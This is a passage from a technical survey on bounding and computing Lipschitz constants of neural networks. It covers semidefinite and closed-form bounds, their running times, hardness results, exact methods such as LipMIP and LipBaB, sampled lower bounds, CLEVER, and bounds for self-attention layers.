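Around x = 3 with radius 2.5, the first neuron has midpoint 1 and half-width 0, and the second has midpoint and half-width 1/2. The midpoint term is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 and the remainder is 1/2, so the bound is 1, the exact regional constant. If every neuron has a fixed slope, H is zero and the formula gives the norm of the Jacobian. LipLT therefore has the correct limit as the region shrinks, unlike the CF variant.

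Chord slopes turn this formula into a base-point bound. Around x = 3, the second neuron's chord slopes lie in [0.8, 1], with midpoint 0.9 and half-width 0.1. The midpoint term is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the remainder is 0.1. The total is 0.2, the exact base-point constant. Whether a method has a closed form and whether it measures changes from one point are therefore separate choices:

| Method, around x = 3 with radius 2.5 | Tangent slopes: regional constant | Chord slopes: base-point constant |
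|---|---|---|
| LipLT formula | 1 | 0.2 |
| Semidefinite program, one multiplier per neuron | 1 | 0.2 |

Avant and Morgansen's algorithm has a closed form and uses chord slopes, but it gives a bound of 2 in this example because it takes a norm after every layer.

For one hidden layer with the same slope interval for every neuron, LipSDP with a single multiplier is at least as tight as LipLT. With one quadratic constraint, the semidefinite program computes exactly the largest output change that the constraint allows. LipLT bounds the same change by maximizing its two terms separately, even though their maxima may occur in different directions.

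### What the programs cost

LipSDP's running time grows polynomially with the number of neurons. Its matrix has about as many rows as the network has neurons, and standard interior-point solvers reach a chosen accuracy in polynomial time. If the solver ignores the zeros in the matrix, each step takes on the order of n⁴ operations for n neurons, and the number of steps grows roughly as √n. Other papers also describe the growth as polynomial, but Xu and Sivaranjani incorrectly state that it is exponential in depth.

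In the timings that Xu and Sivaranjani report, LipSDP-Neuron's running time grows roughly as the cube of the depth. With 60 neurons per layer, it took 28, 101, 211 and 417 seconds at 10, 15, 20 and 25 layers. Exponential growth would multiply the time by the same factor with every five added layers, but the factors were 3.6, 2.1 and 2.0.

An earlier method by Combettes and Pesquet takes exponential time. In the same tests, it took 5 seconds for 10 layers, 201 seconds for 15 and 8,336 seconds for 20, or about 40 times longer for every five layers added.

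Cubic growth is still too fast for large networks. At that rate, a network ten times deeper than the 25-layer one would take nearly five days. Fazlyab and colleagues found similar growth with width. For one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5.2 seconds with 500 neurons and 735 seconds with 3,000. They handled 50,000 neurons in about 12 minutes by splitting a 500-layer network into 5-layer pieces and multiplying their bounds. The product is a valid bound, but it doesn't account for any cancellation between pieces.

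Chordal sparsity reduces the computation without this loss. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses a theorem about matrices whose nonzero blocks follow certain patterns to replace the large semidefinite condition with an equivalent set of small ones, which the solver still handles jointly. ECLipsE also uses small conditions, but it fixes the multipliers of one layer before moving on to the next. With multipliers for single neurons, the chordal program has the same optimum as LipSDP-Neuron. Any version with multipliers for pairs of neurons has the same flaw as LipSDP-Network.

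ECLipsE-Gen-Local solves one program per layer, so its time grows linearly with depth if the width stays fixed, but it grows much faster with width. For 70-layer networks with ELU activations, doubling the width from 60 to 120 neurons raised Acc's time from 131 to 1,431 seconds, Fast's from 95 to 352 seconds and CF's from 1.0 to 3.4 seconds. Even CF must invert a matrix as wide as the layer at each step, which is a serious obstacle for convolutional layers with tens of thousands of neurons.

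LipLT needs no solver and no matrix inverse. The number of norms it computes grows with the square of the depth, because it considers every run of consecutive layers. Global versions of all these methods need to run only once per network, and regional versions once per region.

### Activations that act on several neurons

The slope conditions apply to activations that act on each neuron separately. GroupSort instead sorts the pre-activations within small groups, and with groups of two it is the MaxMin activation used by Huang and colleagues. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) derives quadratic constraints for GroupSort.

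Two properties of sorting are enough to see how such constraints work. Sorting never increases the distance between two vectors, and it preserves the sum of their entries. If v and w are the changes before and after sorting within a group, then

λ(‖v‖² − ‖w‖²) + γ((Σv_i)² − (Σw_i)²) ≥ 0

for every λ ≥ 0 and every real γ, because the second term is always zero. For example, max(x, −x) + min(x, −x) is always 0, but the norm-product bound is 2. With γ = 1, the constraint cancels the squared change in the output, and the program's bound tends to 0 as λ does.

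## Computing the constant exactly, and checking a bound from below

An upper bound alone is not enough to determine how far it lies above the true constant. For a small piecewise linear network, an algorithm can compute the regional constant exactly. For a larger network, lower bounds limit how loose an upper bound can be, and they sometimes show that the upper bound is wrong.

### The generalised Jacobian

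A ReLU network can lack a Jacobian at inputs where a neuron switches on or off. Frank Clarke's generalised Jacobian replaces the missing matrix with the set of all limits of Jacobians at differentiable points approaching the input, together with all weighted averages of these limits. At x = −1 the slope of the ramp network jumps from 0 to 1, so its generalised Jacobian there is the interval [0, 1].

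Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, prove that

L(X) = sup ‖G‖, over every matrix G in the generalised Jacobian at some x in X.

The formula holds for any norms and any number of outputs. Jordan and Dimakis state it for every open set X, but their proof integrates along the segment between two inputs. X must therefore also be convex, as the ramp network's two flat intervals showed.

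Among all weighted averages of a set of matrices, the largest norm always occurs at one of the matrices themselves. At a kink, these matrices are the Jacobians of the neighbouring linear pieces. The regional constant of a ReLU network is therefore the largest norm among the Jacobians of the pieces that overlap the region. There are finitely many pieces, so an exact method only has to search them.

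Automatic differentiation, the standard software for computing gradients, can return a matrix outside the generalised Jacobian. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − relu(x) + relu(−x), which equals x and so has slope 1 everywhere. PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so at x = 0 it returns a slope of 2. A program that used this value as a lower bound would reject the correct constant of 1.

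The error arises because two neurons switch at the same input. In a network with d inputs, the points where one neuron switches normally form surfaces of dimension d − 1, and requiring another neuron to switch at the same points lowers the dimension by one. Jordan and Dimakis say that such a network is in general position. They prove that the chain rule then always gives a member of the generalised Jacobian, and that a network with random weights and biases is in general position with probability one. A network without biases may not be, because every first-layer neuron switches at the zero input, which for unnormalised images is a black picture. Moving the input by a small random amount avoids the problem.

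### How hard the problem is

Scaman and Virmaux proved the first hardness result, that computing the exact constant in the 2-norm is NP-hard for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extend this to every p-norm, including the ∞-norm. With two hidden layers, even approximating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard. Froese and colleagues count the output layer, so they call these networks two-layer and three-layer.

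Approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is also NP-hard. Froese and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network f with one hidden layer ever has a positive output. We can evaluate f at any input x0. If f(x0) is positive, the answer is yes. Otherwise relu(f) is 0 at x0, and its Lipschitz constant is 0 exactly when f is never positive. An approximation within any factor distinguishes zero from nonzero, so it would tell us whether f is ever positive. The same argument applies to the base-point constant at x0, so the problem is still NP-hard when one input is fixed.

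Jordan and Dimakis had earlier proved a similar result for the 1-norm and the ∞-norm, using the ramp network minus 1 as the main component of their proof. They translate a graph into a network with one input per vertex, and the ramp limits each input to the range from −1 to 1. A second layer has one neuron per vertex, which switches on only if that vertex's value is close to 1 and the values of all neighbouring vertices are close to −1. Each active neuron adds exactly 1 to the largest possible 1-norm of the gradient. This maximum therefore equals the size of the largest set of vertices with no edges between them, which is very hard to approximate.

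Restricting the number of inputs, d, helps only to a limited extent. Froese and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm runs in time f(d) times a polynomial in the network's size, for any function f. This rules out, for example, 2^d times a polynomial, which would be acceptable for five inputs. Listing all linear pieces takes about n^(hd) steps for h hidden layers of n neurons, and Froese and colleagues prove that this is essentially optimal if the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of logical satisfiability problems, holds.

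For a network with a single input and a fixed number of layers, listing the linear pieces takes polynomial time. If depth can grow, listing them can take exponential time, because a chain of n small layers can divide an interval into 2^n pieces. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that, for deep ReLU networks with one input and one output, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio below 22/21 for the Lipschitz constant unless P = NP.

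| ReLU network | Norm | NP-hard task |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | every p-norm | exact constant |
| Two hidden layers | every p-norm | approximation within any fixed factor |
| One input, one output, any depth | absolute value | approximation within a ratio below 22/21 |

Input-convex networks, whose weights after the first layer are all nonnegative, are an exception. The slope of a convex function never decreases along a line, so the steepest slope in a direction v occurs in the limit far out along it. For these networks, that slope equals the output at v with all biases removed. In the 1-norm, checking both directions along each coordinate axis is enough, which takes 2d forward passes. In the ∞-norm, checking the 2^d vectors with entries 1 and −1 is enough. Froese and colleagues prove the corresponding complexity results. In the 2-norm no such short list of directions exists, and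 *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) finds that the problem stays hard even for networks with few inputs.

### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program optimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Jordan and Dimakis use one in LipMIP, which computes the regional constant in the 1-norm or the ∞-norm for a ReLU network in general position. The program encodes the forward pass and the gradient calculation.

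Suppose bound propagation has shown that the pre-activation y of an unstable neuron lies in [l, u] and that the gradient g reaching the neuron lies in [L, U]. A variable a, restricted to 0 or 1, represents the neuron's slope. The constraints

l(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ ua

make a equal to 1 when y is positive and 0 when it is negative. A second set,

La ≤ z ≤ Ua and g − U(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ g − L(1 − a),

makes z equal to ag, the gradient that leaves the neuron. The solver then maximises the norm of the gradient at the network's input.

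Methods that use only slope ranges can combine slopes that no single input produces. LipMIP excludes such combinations because the same input x determines every pre-activation. If the solver stops early, its current upper bound is still sound. Allowing each a to take any value from 0 to 1 turns the problem into an ordinary linear program, LipLP, which is much faster to solve and also gives a sound bound.

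LipMIP also needs the general-position condition to guarantee an exact answer. For relu(x) − relu(−x), its constraints allow both neurons to have slope 1 at x = 0, so it returns 2 instead of the true constant, 1.

Jordan and Dimakis tested other methods against exact values on two sets of networks with three hidden layers of 20 to 30 neurons. One set distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, and they computed its constants within an ∞-norm distance of 0.1 of a point. The other classified synthetic data with 10 inputs, and they computed its constants over the whole unit cube. The table gives the ratio of each result to the exact constant, converted from their percentage errors.

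| Method | Type of result | Digits: ratio | Digits: time | Synthetic: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | lower bound | 0.58 | 0.33 s | 0.67 |
| CLEVER | estimate | 0.63 | 21 s | 1.28 |
| LipMIP | exact | 1 | 69 s | 1 |
| LipLP | upper bound | 1.39 | 0.23 s | 4.62 |
| Fast-Lip | upper bound | 1.63 | 0.002 s | 4.88 |
| LipSDP | upper bound | 2.14 | 21 s | 1.39 |
| SeqLip | estimate | 2.20 | 0.02 s | 1.99 |
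| Norm product | upper bound | 3.13 | under 0.001 s | 10.97 |

LipSDP, whose slope intervals do not depend on the region, is looser than Fast-Lip on the small region and much tighter on the large one. Part of this looseness may come from converting its 2-norm bound to another norm. In a separate experiment, Jordan and Dimakis found that the errors of the approximate methods grew during training, so a comparison on untrained networks can be misleading.

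### Splitting the region into linear pieces

Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan (2021), in *LipBaB*, compute the constant of a ReLU network exactly in any p-norm by dividing the region until the relevant parts are linear:

1. Find the pre-activation ranges and mark each neuron as on, off or undecided.
2. Bound every entry of the Jacobian with interval arithmetic, and take the norm of the matrix of largest absolute values.
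3. Select the part of the region with the largest bound and find the first layer in it that has an undecided neuron. All earlier neurons are fixed there, so the neuron's pre-activation is a linear function of the input. Split the part along the plane where this function is zero.
4. Use linear programs to discard empty parts and to find any other neurons that the split has decided.
5. Bound the new parts and repeat. Stop when the part with the largest bound has no undecided neurons.

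The bound on that last part is the norm of an actual Jacobian, and no other part can exceed it, so it is the exact constant. For the ramp network around 3 with radius 2.5, splitting once at x = 1 gives one part with slope 1 and one with slope 0, so the constant is 1.

Each split in LipBaB also restricts the input, which rules out the impossible combination that kept the bound from Shi and colleagues' branching at 2 for relu(x) − relu(−x). Splitting at x = 0 fixes the state of both neurons at once, and the result is 1. LipBaB also requires each pre-activation to be strictly positive or negative, which excludes the kink that causes LipMIP's error.

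*ExLipBaB* extends the method to any continuous piecewise linear activation, including max pooling and MaxMin. It starts with a lower bound from sampled Jacobians and discards every part whose upper bound falls below the best lower bound found so far. If the search stops early, it returns an upper and a lower bound. On the four networks for which Bhowmick and colleagues had published exact constants, it reproduced their values to more than ten decimal places.

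The main region-size experiment used a MaxMin network with 11 inputs, two hidden layers of 24 neurons and one output, trained on wine-quality data. The constants are in the 2-norm.

| Range of each input | Time | Exact constant |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 5.1 s | 3.32 |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 40.4 s | 3.61 |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | 136 s | 4.12 |
| −1 to 1 | 365 s | 4.23 |
| whole space | about 6 minutes | 4.23 |

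The running time rose 72-fold and the Lipschitz constant rose 27% between the smallest range and the range from −1 to 1. Exact computation is feasible on a small region mainly because the region overlaps fewer of the network's linear pieces.

The computation for the same architecture with ReLU had not finished after 12 hours. One likely reason is that 48 ReLU neurons have 2^48 on-off combinations, while 24 MaxMin pairs have 2^24 possible orderings. But the number of combinations does not reliably predict the running time. For networks trained on abalone data, the ReLU version took 21 seconds and the MaxMin version took 358. The running time also depends on how many parts the algorithm can discard early, which varies with the trained weights.

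### Lower bounds for larger networks

The norm of the Jacobian at any differentiable point of a region is a lower bound on the regional constant, and the largest norm among many sampled points gives the tightest such bound. For a large Jacobian, power iteration can estimate the norm from products with vectors, without forming the matrix. Stopping it early gives a value that is too low, but this is still a valid lower bound.

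Random points can miss a steep part. On the ramp network around 3 with radius 2.5, the slope is 1 only for inputs between 0.5 and 1, which make up a tenth of the region. The chance that 20 uniform samples all miss these inputs is 0.9^20, or about 12%, in which case the lower bound is 0. A 99% chance of hitting the steep part at least once requires 44 samples. If the steep part filled a millionth of the region, the same chance would require about 4.6 million samples.

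High dimensions make this worse. For the wine network with a constant of 4.23, *ExLipBaB* evaluated 5 million grid points and obtained a lower bound of only 1.629. With 11 inputs, a grid of that size has about four values per coordinate. The lower bound was much tighter for a smaller ReLU network on the same data, at 1.677 against an exact 1.74.

Gradient ascent can search more efficiently. Luo and colleagues maximise the gradient's norm using automatic differentiation and Adam, a standard optimiser, assuming that the network has second derivatives. In a ReLU network, the Jacobian is constant on each piece, so its norm has zero gradient and gradient ascent cannot move. One can instead run the ascent on a copy with smooth activations, then evaluate the original network's Jacobian at the points found. Another option is to maximise the ratio of output change to input change between two inputs,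 varying both. Only the final evaluation has to use the original network, because any ratio or Jacobian norm that the original network attains is a valid lower bound.

For the base-point constant, the search maximises

‖f(x) − f(x0)‖ / ‖x − x0‖

over x, moving x back into the region whenever a step leaves it. Around 3, this ratio is (1 − x)/(3 − x) for inputs below 1. It grows as x falls, so an ascent that starts there ends at 0.5 with the exact value, 0.2. An ascent that starts above 1 finds a ratio and a gradient of 0 and stays where it is. The search therefore needs many starting points, and 20 random ones again fail with probability 12%.

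Only ratios measured from x0 and the Jacobian norm at x0 are valid lower bounds on the base-point constant. The Jacobian norm at another point can exceed this constant. For example, the slope at 0.7 is 1, but the base-point constant around 3 is 0.2. A test that used Jacobians at other points could reject a correct bound.

### How large the gaps are

Dividing the upper bound by a lower bound overstates how loose the upper bound is whenever the search for the lower bound has missed the steepest part. A ratio of 3 could mean that the upper bound is three times the true constant, that the lower bound is a third of it, or that both bounds are off by smaller factors.

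Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured this gap in the 2-norm, with the norm-product bound as the upper bound and the largest Jacobian norm over training examples as the lower bound. For a small classifier with two inputs, the lower bound was 135.8 and the upper bound 389.1, a ratio of 2.9. Sampling a million points across the input square raised the lower bound to 144.2 and reduced the ratio to 2.7.

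For ResNet50, an image classifier with 50 layers, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude after training on ImageNet. Even before training, the upper bound was around 10^27. To look for steeper inputs, Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms for the smaller ResNet18 and evaluated a million mixtures of them, but the distribution of norms moved up by less than a factor of two. Adversarial changes to CIFAR-10 images also raised the lower bound only slightly.

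Khromov and Singh conclude that the lower bound follows the constant over realistic inputs much more closely than the upper bound does. For large networks, they compare one lower bound only with another, so all the samples could have missed a steep part of the function. On small networks with known constants, sampling recovered between 39% and 96% of the true value, which gives some idea of the likely error. Even if sampling underestimated the constant for ResNet50 by a factor of 1,000, the upper bound would still be about 37 orders of magnitude too high.

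These lower bounds can take a lot of computation. One ImageNet Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, and Khromov and Singh estimate that evaluating all 1.2 million training images once takes almost as much computation as training the network. They used 200,000 images for ResNet50 and found that this kind of subsampling changed the results little.

### Extreme-value estimates

CLEVER, a method from 2018, estimates the largest gradient norm around an input from samples that may not include it. It draws batches of random points around the input, records the largest norm in each batch, and fits a distribution with a finite upper end to these maxima. The fitted upper end is the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. Dividing the gap between two class scores by this estimate gives an estimate of how far the input can move before the predicted class changes.

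The fit works best if gradient norms vary continuously near their maximum, but in a ReLU network they take finitely many values. Around the point 3 on the ramp network, the largest gradient norm in a batch of 20 samples is 1 with probability 88% and 0 otherwise, and no smooth curve describes these two values well. A large network has so many pieces that its norms can look continuous, but the fit still cannot account for a steep part that no sample reached. In Jordan and Dimakis's tests, CLEVER was 37% too low for the digit networks and 28% too high for the synthetic ones.

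Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He shows that the estimate can fail when a network masks its gradients, meaning that they are tiny or uninformative at most inputs although the output can still change sharply nearby. CLEVER, which estimates the constant from sampled gradients, then underestimates it and so overestimates the distance within which the input is safe.

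CLEVER's developers reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that their method uses the scores before the final conversion to probabilities, so saturation in that conversion does not hide the gradients. They also argue that because the method samples many perturbed images, some are likely to fall outside a small region with masked gradients. They treat non-differentiable layers, such as one that rounds pixel values, as a separate case.

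The reply addresses some common forms of masking, but the estimate is still not a bound. Suppose a function rises linearly by 2 over an interval of width 0.001 and is flat elsewhere in a region of width 5. Its Lipschitz constant is 2,000, but there is an 82% chance that the gradient is 0 at all of 1,000 uniformly sampled points. A staircase function is worse, since its gradient is zero wherever it exists and its Lipschitz constant is infinite.

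### Sound, statistical and heuristic results

LipMIP, LipBaB and ordinary bound propagation give sound results under their stated conditions, apart from rounding. A sampled Jacobian norm is an equally certain lower bound. CLEVER and SeqLip are heuristics that may come close to the true constant, but there is no guarantee on the direction or size of their error.

A statistical result has a stated probability of being correct. If the largest of n random samples of a quantity is m, then with confidence 1 − R^n, the quantity exceeds m on at most a fraction 1 − R of the region. For the 20 gradients on the ramp network, setting R = 0.9 gives 88% confidence that at most 10% of the region is steeper than the steepest sample. This does not limit how much steeper that part can be.

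Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, apply this idea to robustness verification. They estimate each neuron's pre-activation range from random inputs, then use these ranges in linear bound propagation. The sampled ranges are usually narrower than those from propagation, which tightens the linear bounds. They add results from extreme-value theory to limit the size of possible violations as well as their frequency.

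With at least 99% confidence, their method verified distances up to 3.62 times those from worst-case methods. The same sampled ranges could tighten a bound on the Jacobian, but the resulting Lipschitz bound would also be statistical. A guarantee about most of the region suits random noise better than an attack, because an attacker chooses the input and needs only one violation.

### Signs of a faulty bound

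An upper bound is wrong if it falls below a valid lower bound. In *ExLipBaB*'s tests on the smaller ReLU wine network, the unsound variant LipSDP-Network gave 1.30 as an upper bound. Sampling gave a lower bound of 1.677 in 2.65 seconds, which was enough to refute the 1.30 without the exact value of 1.74. An upper bound that passes this test may still be too low, because the search may have missed the steepest inputs.

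Power iteration can cause an error of this kind because it approaches a matrix's 2-norm from below. For a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.99 and a starting vector that weights both equally, the estimate after ten steps is 0.996. The same relative error in each of 50 layers would make a norm product 18% too low. Running more steps and checking whether the estimate rises reveals the problem but does not guarantee an upper bound. A safe alternative is to compute (MᵀM)^k, take the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and raise the result to the power 1/(2k). This approaches the norm of M from above and gives 1.013 in the example for k = 10.

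Rounding can also make a valid bound appear to be violated. Near 10, neighbouring numbers in 32-bit arithmetic are about 10⁻⁶ apart. If two inputs are also only 10⁻⁶ apart, rounding alone can change the measured ratio by about 1. If an apparent violation disappears in 64-bit arithmetic or when the inputs are farther apart, it comes from the test, not the bound. At such short distances, the Jacobian is more reliable than a ratio.

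Exact methods are sensitive to rounding in another way, because a tiny change in a bias can create a new linear piece. The function relu(x) − relu(−x) has Lipschitz constant 1. Adding 10⁻⁹ to the first neuron's pre-activation makes both neurons active on an interval of width 10⁻⁹, where the slope is 2. The exact constant rises from 1 to 2, although the output changes by at most 10⁻⁹. A solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ cannot reliably distinguish the two networks, so the larger value is the safe one to report.

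Mismatched norms often produce a discrepancy close to the square root of the number of inputs. For the sum of 784 pixels, the 2-norm and ∞-norm constants differ by a factor of 28. Input scaling causes similar mistakes. If a program divides each pixel by 0.25 before it reaches the network, the network's constant must be multiplied by 4 to apply to the original pixels. Testing on a linear function with known weights exposes both mistakes immediately.

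Another test is to compute the bound at a series of shrinking radii. A bound that falls below the norm of the Jacobian at the centre is wrong, whatever the radius. A bound that levels off above that norm may be sound but loose. On the ramp network, for example, Avant and Morgansen's bound around the point 3 is 2, although the Jacobian there is 0. If the bound does not change with the radius, the program may also be returning a global bound without using the region.

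## Local bounds for self-attention

The methods so far rely on weight matrices that are the same for every input. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many image classifiers, also contain self-attention layers, which average their inputs with weights that depend on those inputs. This dependence makes the Lipschitz constant infinite over the whole input space, so a regional bound can be finite only if the region is bounded.

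### The layer and its Jacobian

The input to a self-attention layer is a sequence of n vectors x_1, …, x_n, known as tokens. A token represents a piece of text in a language model and a patch of the picture in an image classifier. For every pair of tokens, the layer computes a score s_ij = (Ax_i)·x_j, where A is the product of two learned matrices, scaled by a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights,

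P_ij = e^(s_ij) / Σ_k e^(s_ik),

which are positive and add up to 1 for each i. Output i is V Σ_j P_ij x_j, a weighted average of the tokens multiplied by another learned matrix, V. Most layers run several such computations, or heads, in parallel and combine the results. The bounds below are for one head and use the 2-norm, taken over all the entries of all the tokens together.

Two tokens with one number each are enough to make the Jacobian arbitrarily large. Let the tokens be t and s, with A = V = 1. The first output is tp + s(1 − p), where p = 1/(1 + e^(t(s − t))) is the weight that the first token gives itself. At t = 0 both weights are 1/2, and the derivative of the output with respect to t is

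1/2 + s²/4.

This is 25.5 for s = 10 and about 2,500 for s = 100. One factor of s appears because a small change in t changes the gap between the scores by about s times as much. The other appears because the weight then moves between two tokens that are a distance s apart.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant in any p-norm, with any number of heads. A token equal to zero gives equal weight to all tokens, and part of the Jacobian then grows with the variance of the tokens, which has no upper limit. Adding biases to the layer does not make it Lipschitz.

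### Bounds over a ball

Suppose that every token has length at most R. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that the regional constant over all such inputs is at most

√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n).

This bound grows as √n for fixed R and as R² for fixed n. Their proof actually gives n + 1 in place of 4n + 1, which nearly halves the bound when ‖A‖R² is large. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) gives ‖V‖√n(1 + 2‖A‖R²), which improves on the published bound with 4n + 1. For long sequences, however, it is looser than the version with n + 1 once ‖A‖R² exceeds about 0.45.

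Combining steps from the two proofs gives a tighter bound than any of these. The Jacobian has three parts. One averages the changes in the tokens and has norm at most √n. Another comes from the effect of the other tokens on the scores and has norm at most √n‖A‖R². The last comes from the effect of token i on its own row of scores. It has norm at most ‖A‖R², because the variance of vectors of length at most R cannot exceed R² in any direction. The regional constant is therefore at most

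‖V‖(√n + (√n + 1)‖A‖R²).

The table compares the bounds for 100 tokens with ‖V‖ = 1 and ‖A‖R² = 100. This value of ‖A‖R² is realistic, since Castin and colleagues found that a quantity that cannot exceed it was between about 100 and 1,000 in trained language models.

| Bound over the ball | Value |
|---|---|
| Castin and colleagues, as stated | 3,468 |
| Yudin and colleagues | 2,010 |
| Castin and colleagues, with n + 1 | 1,741 |
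| Sum of the three parts | 1,110 |

A constructed example shows how close these values can be to the true constant. In it, A is a negative multiple of the identity, and there are 98 tokens at (R, 0), one at (0, R) and one at (0, −R). Each of the 98 has nearly half its attention weight on each of the other two. Moving those two slightly in opposite directions along the first axis shifts the weights of all 98. The Jacobian's norm is then at least ‖A‖R²√(98/2) = 700, so the last bound in the table is at most 1.6 times the true constant for this layer. The constant can therefore grow with R² and √n at the same time.

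Castin and colleagues attain the √n rate with a simpler arrangement, in which n − 1 identical tokens give nearly all their weight to the remaining one. Moving that token moves n − 1 outputs by the same amount. They also prove that if every token has a unique highest score, the Jacobian's norm is eventually at most about ‖V‖√n as all the tokens are scaled up by the same factor. The set of inputs with tied highest scores has zero volume, but every large ball of radius R contains some of them, so the Lipschitz constant over the ball still grows as R².

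For extremely long sequences, they give a bound that does not depend on n:

‖V‖(1 + 3‖A‖R²)e^(2‖A‖R²).

In the example it is about 10⁸⁹, so it is irrelevant at practical lengths. The bound with n + 1 also holds for masked attention, in which each token gives weight only to itself and earlier tokens, as in most text generators.

### Bounds at a given input

A bound over a ball has to allow for the worst possible attention weights, although the weights at a particular input may be much less sensitive. Yudin and colleagues use the actual weights. Let T be the matrix whose rows are the tokens, P the matrix of attention weights and P_i its row i. They prove that

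‖J(T)‖ ≤ ‖V‖(‖P‖ + 2‖T‖²‖A‖ max_i ‖M(P_i)‖),

where M(p) = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Jacobian of the softmax at weights p. If p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights, the norm of M(p) is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂).

| Attention weights in a row | Norm of M |
|---|---|
| all on one token | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.5, the maximum |
| 1/n on each of n tokens | 1/n |

On ViT-L, a large vision transformer, the formula for the norm of M was 3.5% above the exact value on average. An earlier formula, 2p₁(1 − p₁), was 85% above it.

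When every row concentrates on one token, the second term of the bound vanishes and ‖V‖‖P‖ remains. The norm of P is 1 if each row concentrates on a different token and √n if they all concentrate on the same one. Evenly spread attention reduces M to 1/n and ‖P‖ to 1, but ‖T‖² can be as large as nR², so the second term can be as large as 2‖A‖R² for any number of tokens. Since the formula takes the maximum over rows, a single row split between two tokens is enough to make the whole bound large.

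### Which bounds hold over a radius

Both papers call the Jacobian's norm at one input a local Lipschitz constant, although an upper bound on that norm does not limit how much any nonzero change to the input can alter the output. Yudin and colleagues remark that a bound near the input follows by continuity, but they do not give a radius within which it holds.

The two-token example shows why the radius matters. At the tokens 1 and 10, both rows concentrate on the second token, and the formula gives 1.46, while the true norm of the Jacobian is 1.41. But moving the first token from 1 to 0 changes its output from about 10 to 5, which is 5 times the change in the input.

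To make the formula hold over a radius δ, we can replace each factor by its largest value over the ball. The norm of M never exceeds 1/2 and the norm of P never exceeds √n, so the regional constant is at most

‖V‖(√n + ‖A‖(‖T‖ + δ)²).

For the tokens 1 and 10 with δ = 1, this gives a bound of 123.5. With δ = 0.1, the first token's weight on itself stays below 0.00031. Using this limit in M lowers the bound to 1.54, close to the value at the input. In a real layer, linear bound propagation could supply such limits on the weights.

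Luo and colleagues report a bound by Hu and colleagues (2024) that does state a radius:

n(n + 1)(‖T‖ + δ)²(‖V‖‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖ + ‖V‖),

where W_Q and W_K are the two matrices that make up A. Yudin and colleagues quote the same result without δ, as a bound on the Jacobian at one input. In either form it fails for very small inputs. If two tokens are zero, all the weight matrices have norm 1 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 0.12. Yet moving both tokens by the same vector moves both outputs by that vector, so the constant is at least 1. The formula is sound if ‖T‖ + δ is at least 1, because it then exceeds the bound derived above. It is also much looser, because of the factor n(n + 1).

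An appendix to Castin and colleagues contains another bound on the Jacobian at one input:

√3 ‖V‖ √((ρ²r² + 1)n + ρ²r²),

where r is the largest distance between two tokens and ρ is the largest length of any Ax_i. This too needs a correction, because the proof also requires ρ to be at least the length of every Aᵀx_i. Suppose that A maps (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (1, 0) to zero, V is the identity, and the tokens are (10, 0) and (−10, 0). Then every Ax_i is zero and the stated bound is 2.4, but the Jacobian's norm is at least 100. With the extra condition the bound is sound, and it holds over radius δ if we add √2δ to r and ‖A‖δ to ρ.

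| Result | What it bounds |
|---|---|
| Castin and colleagues, ball bound | every pair of inputs with tokens no longer than R |
| Yudin and colleagues, from attention weights | Jacobian at one input |
| Castin and colleagues, from distances between tokens | Jacobian at one input, after the correction |
| Hu and colleagues, as reported by Luo and colleagues | every pair within δ of an input, if ‖T‖ + δ ≥ 1 |

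A bound for tokens in a ball of radius R also applies around a particular input. If the longest token has length ℓ and the input changes by at most δ, no token becomes longer than ℓ + δ, so we can use R = ℓ + δ.

Fixing one input makes a larger difference here than in a ReLU network, because the base-point constant is finite even over the whole input space. Let D be the largest distance between two tokens of the base point, and change the input by a total length t. The new weights applied to the old tokens give an average within D of the old average. The changes in the tokens themselves move the average by at most t. Over all n outputs, the change is therefore at most

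‖V‖√n(D + t).

Dividing the formula's bound on the change in output by the distance t bounds the ratio of the two, except at very small distances, where the regional bound applies. For the tokens 1 and 10 at t = 1, the formula limits the change in output to 14.1. The regional bound gives 123.5, nearly nine times as much.

### Normalisation

In a transformer, a normalisation layer usually processes the tokens before they enter self-attention. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a token's d entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the bias. With all gains equal to 1 and no bias, every normalised token has length √d, or about 27.7 for d = 768. Learned gains and biases change this length, but it still has a fixed upper limit. Self-attention therefore receives only tokens from a bounded set, so a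 single Lipschitz bound over a ball covers every possible input.

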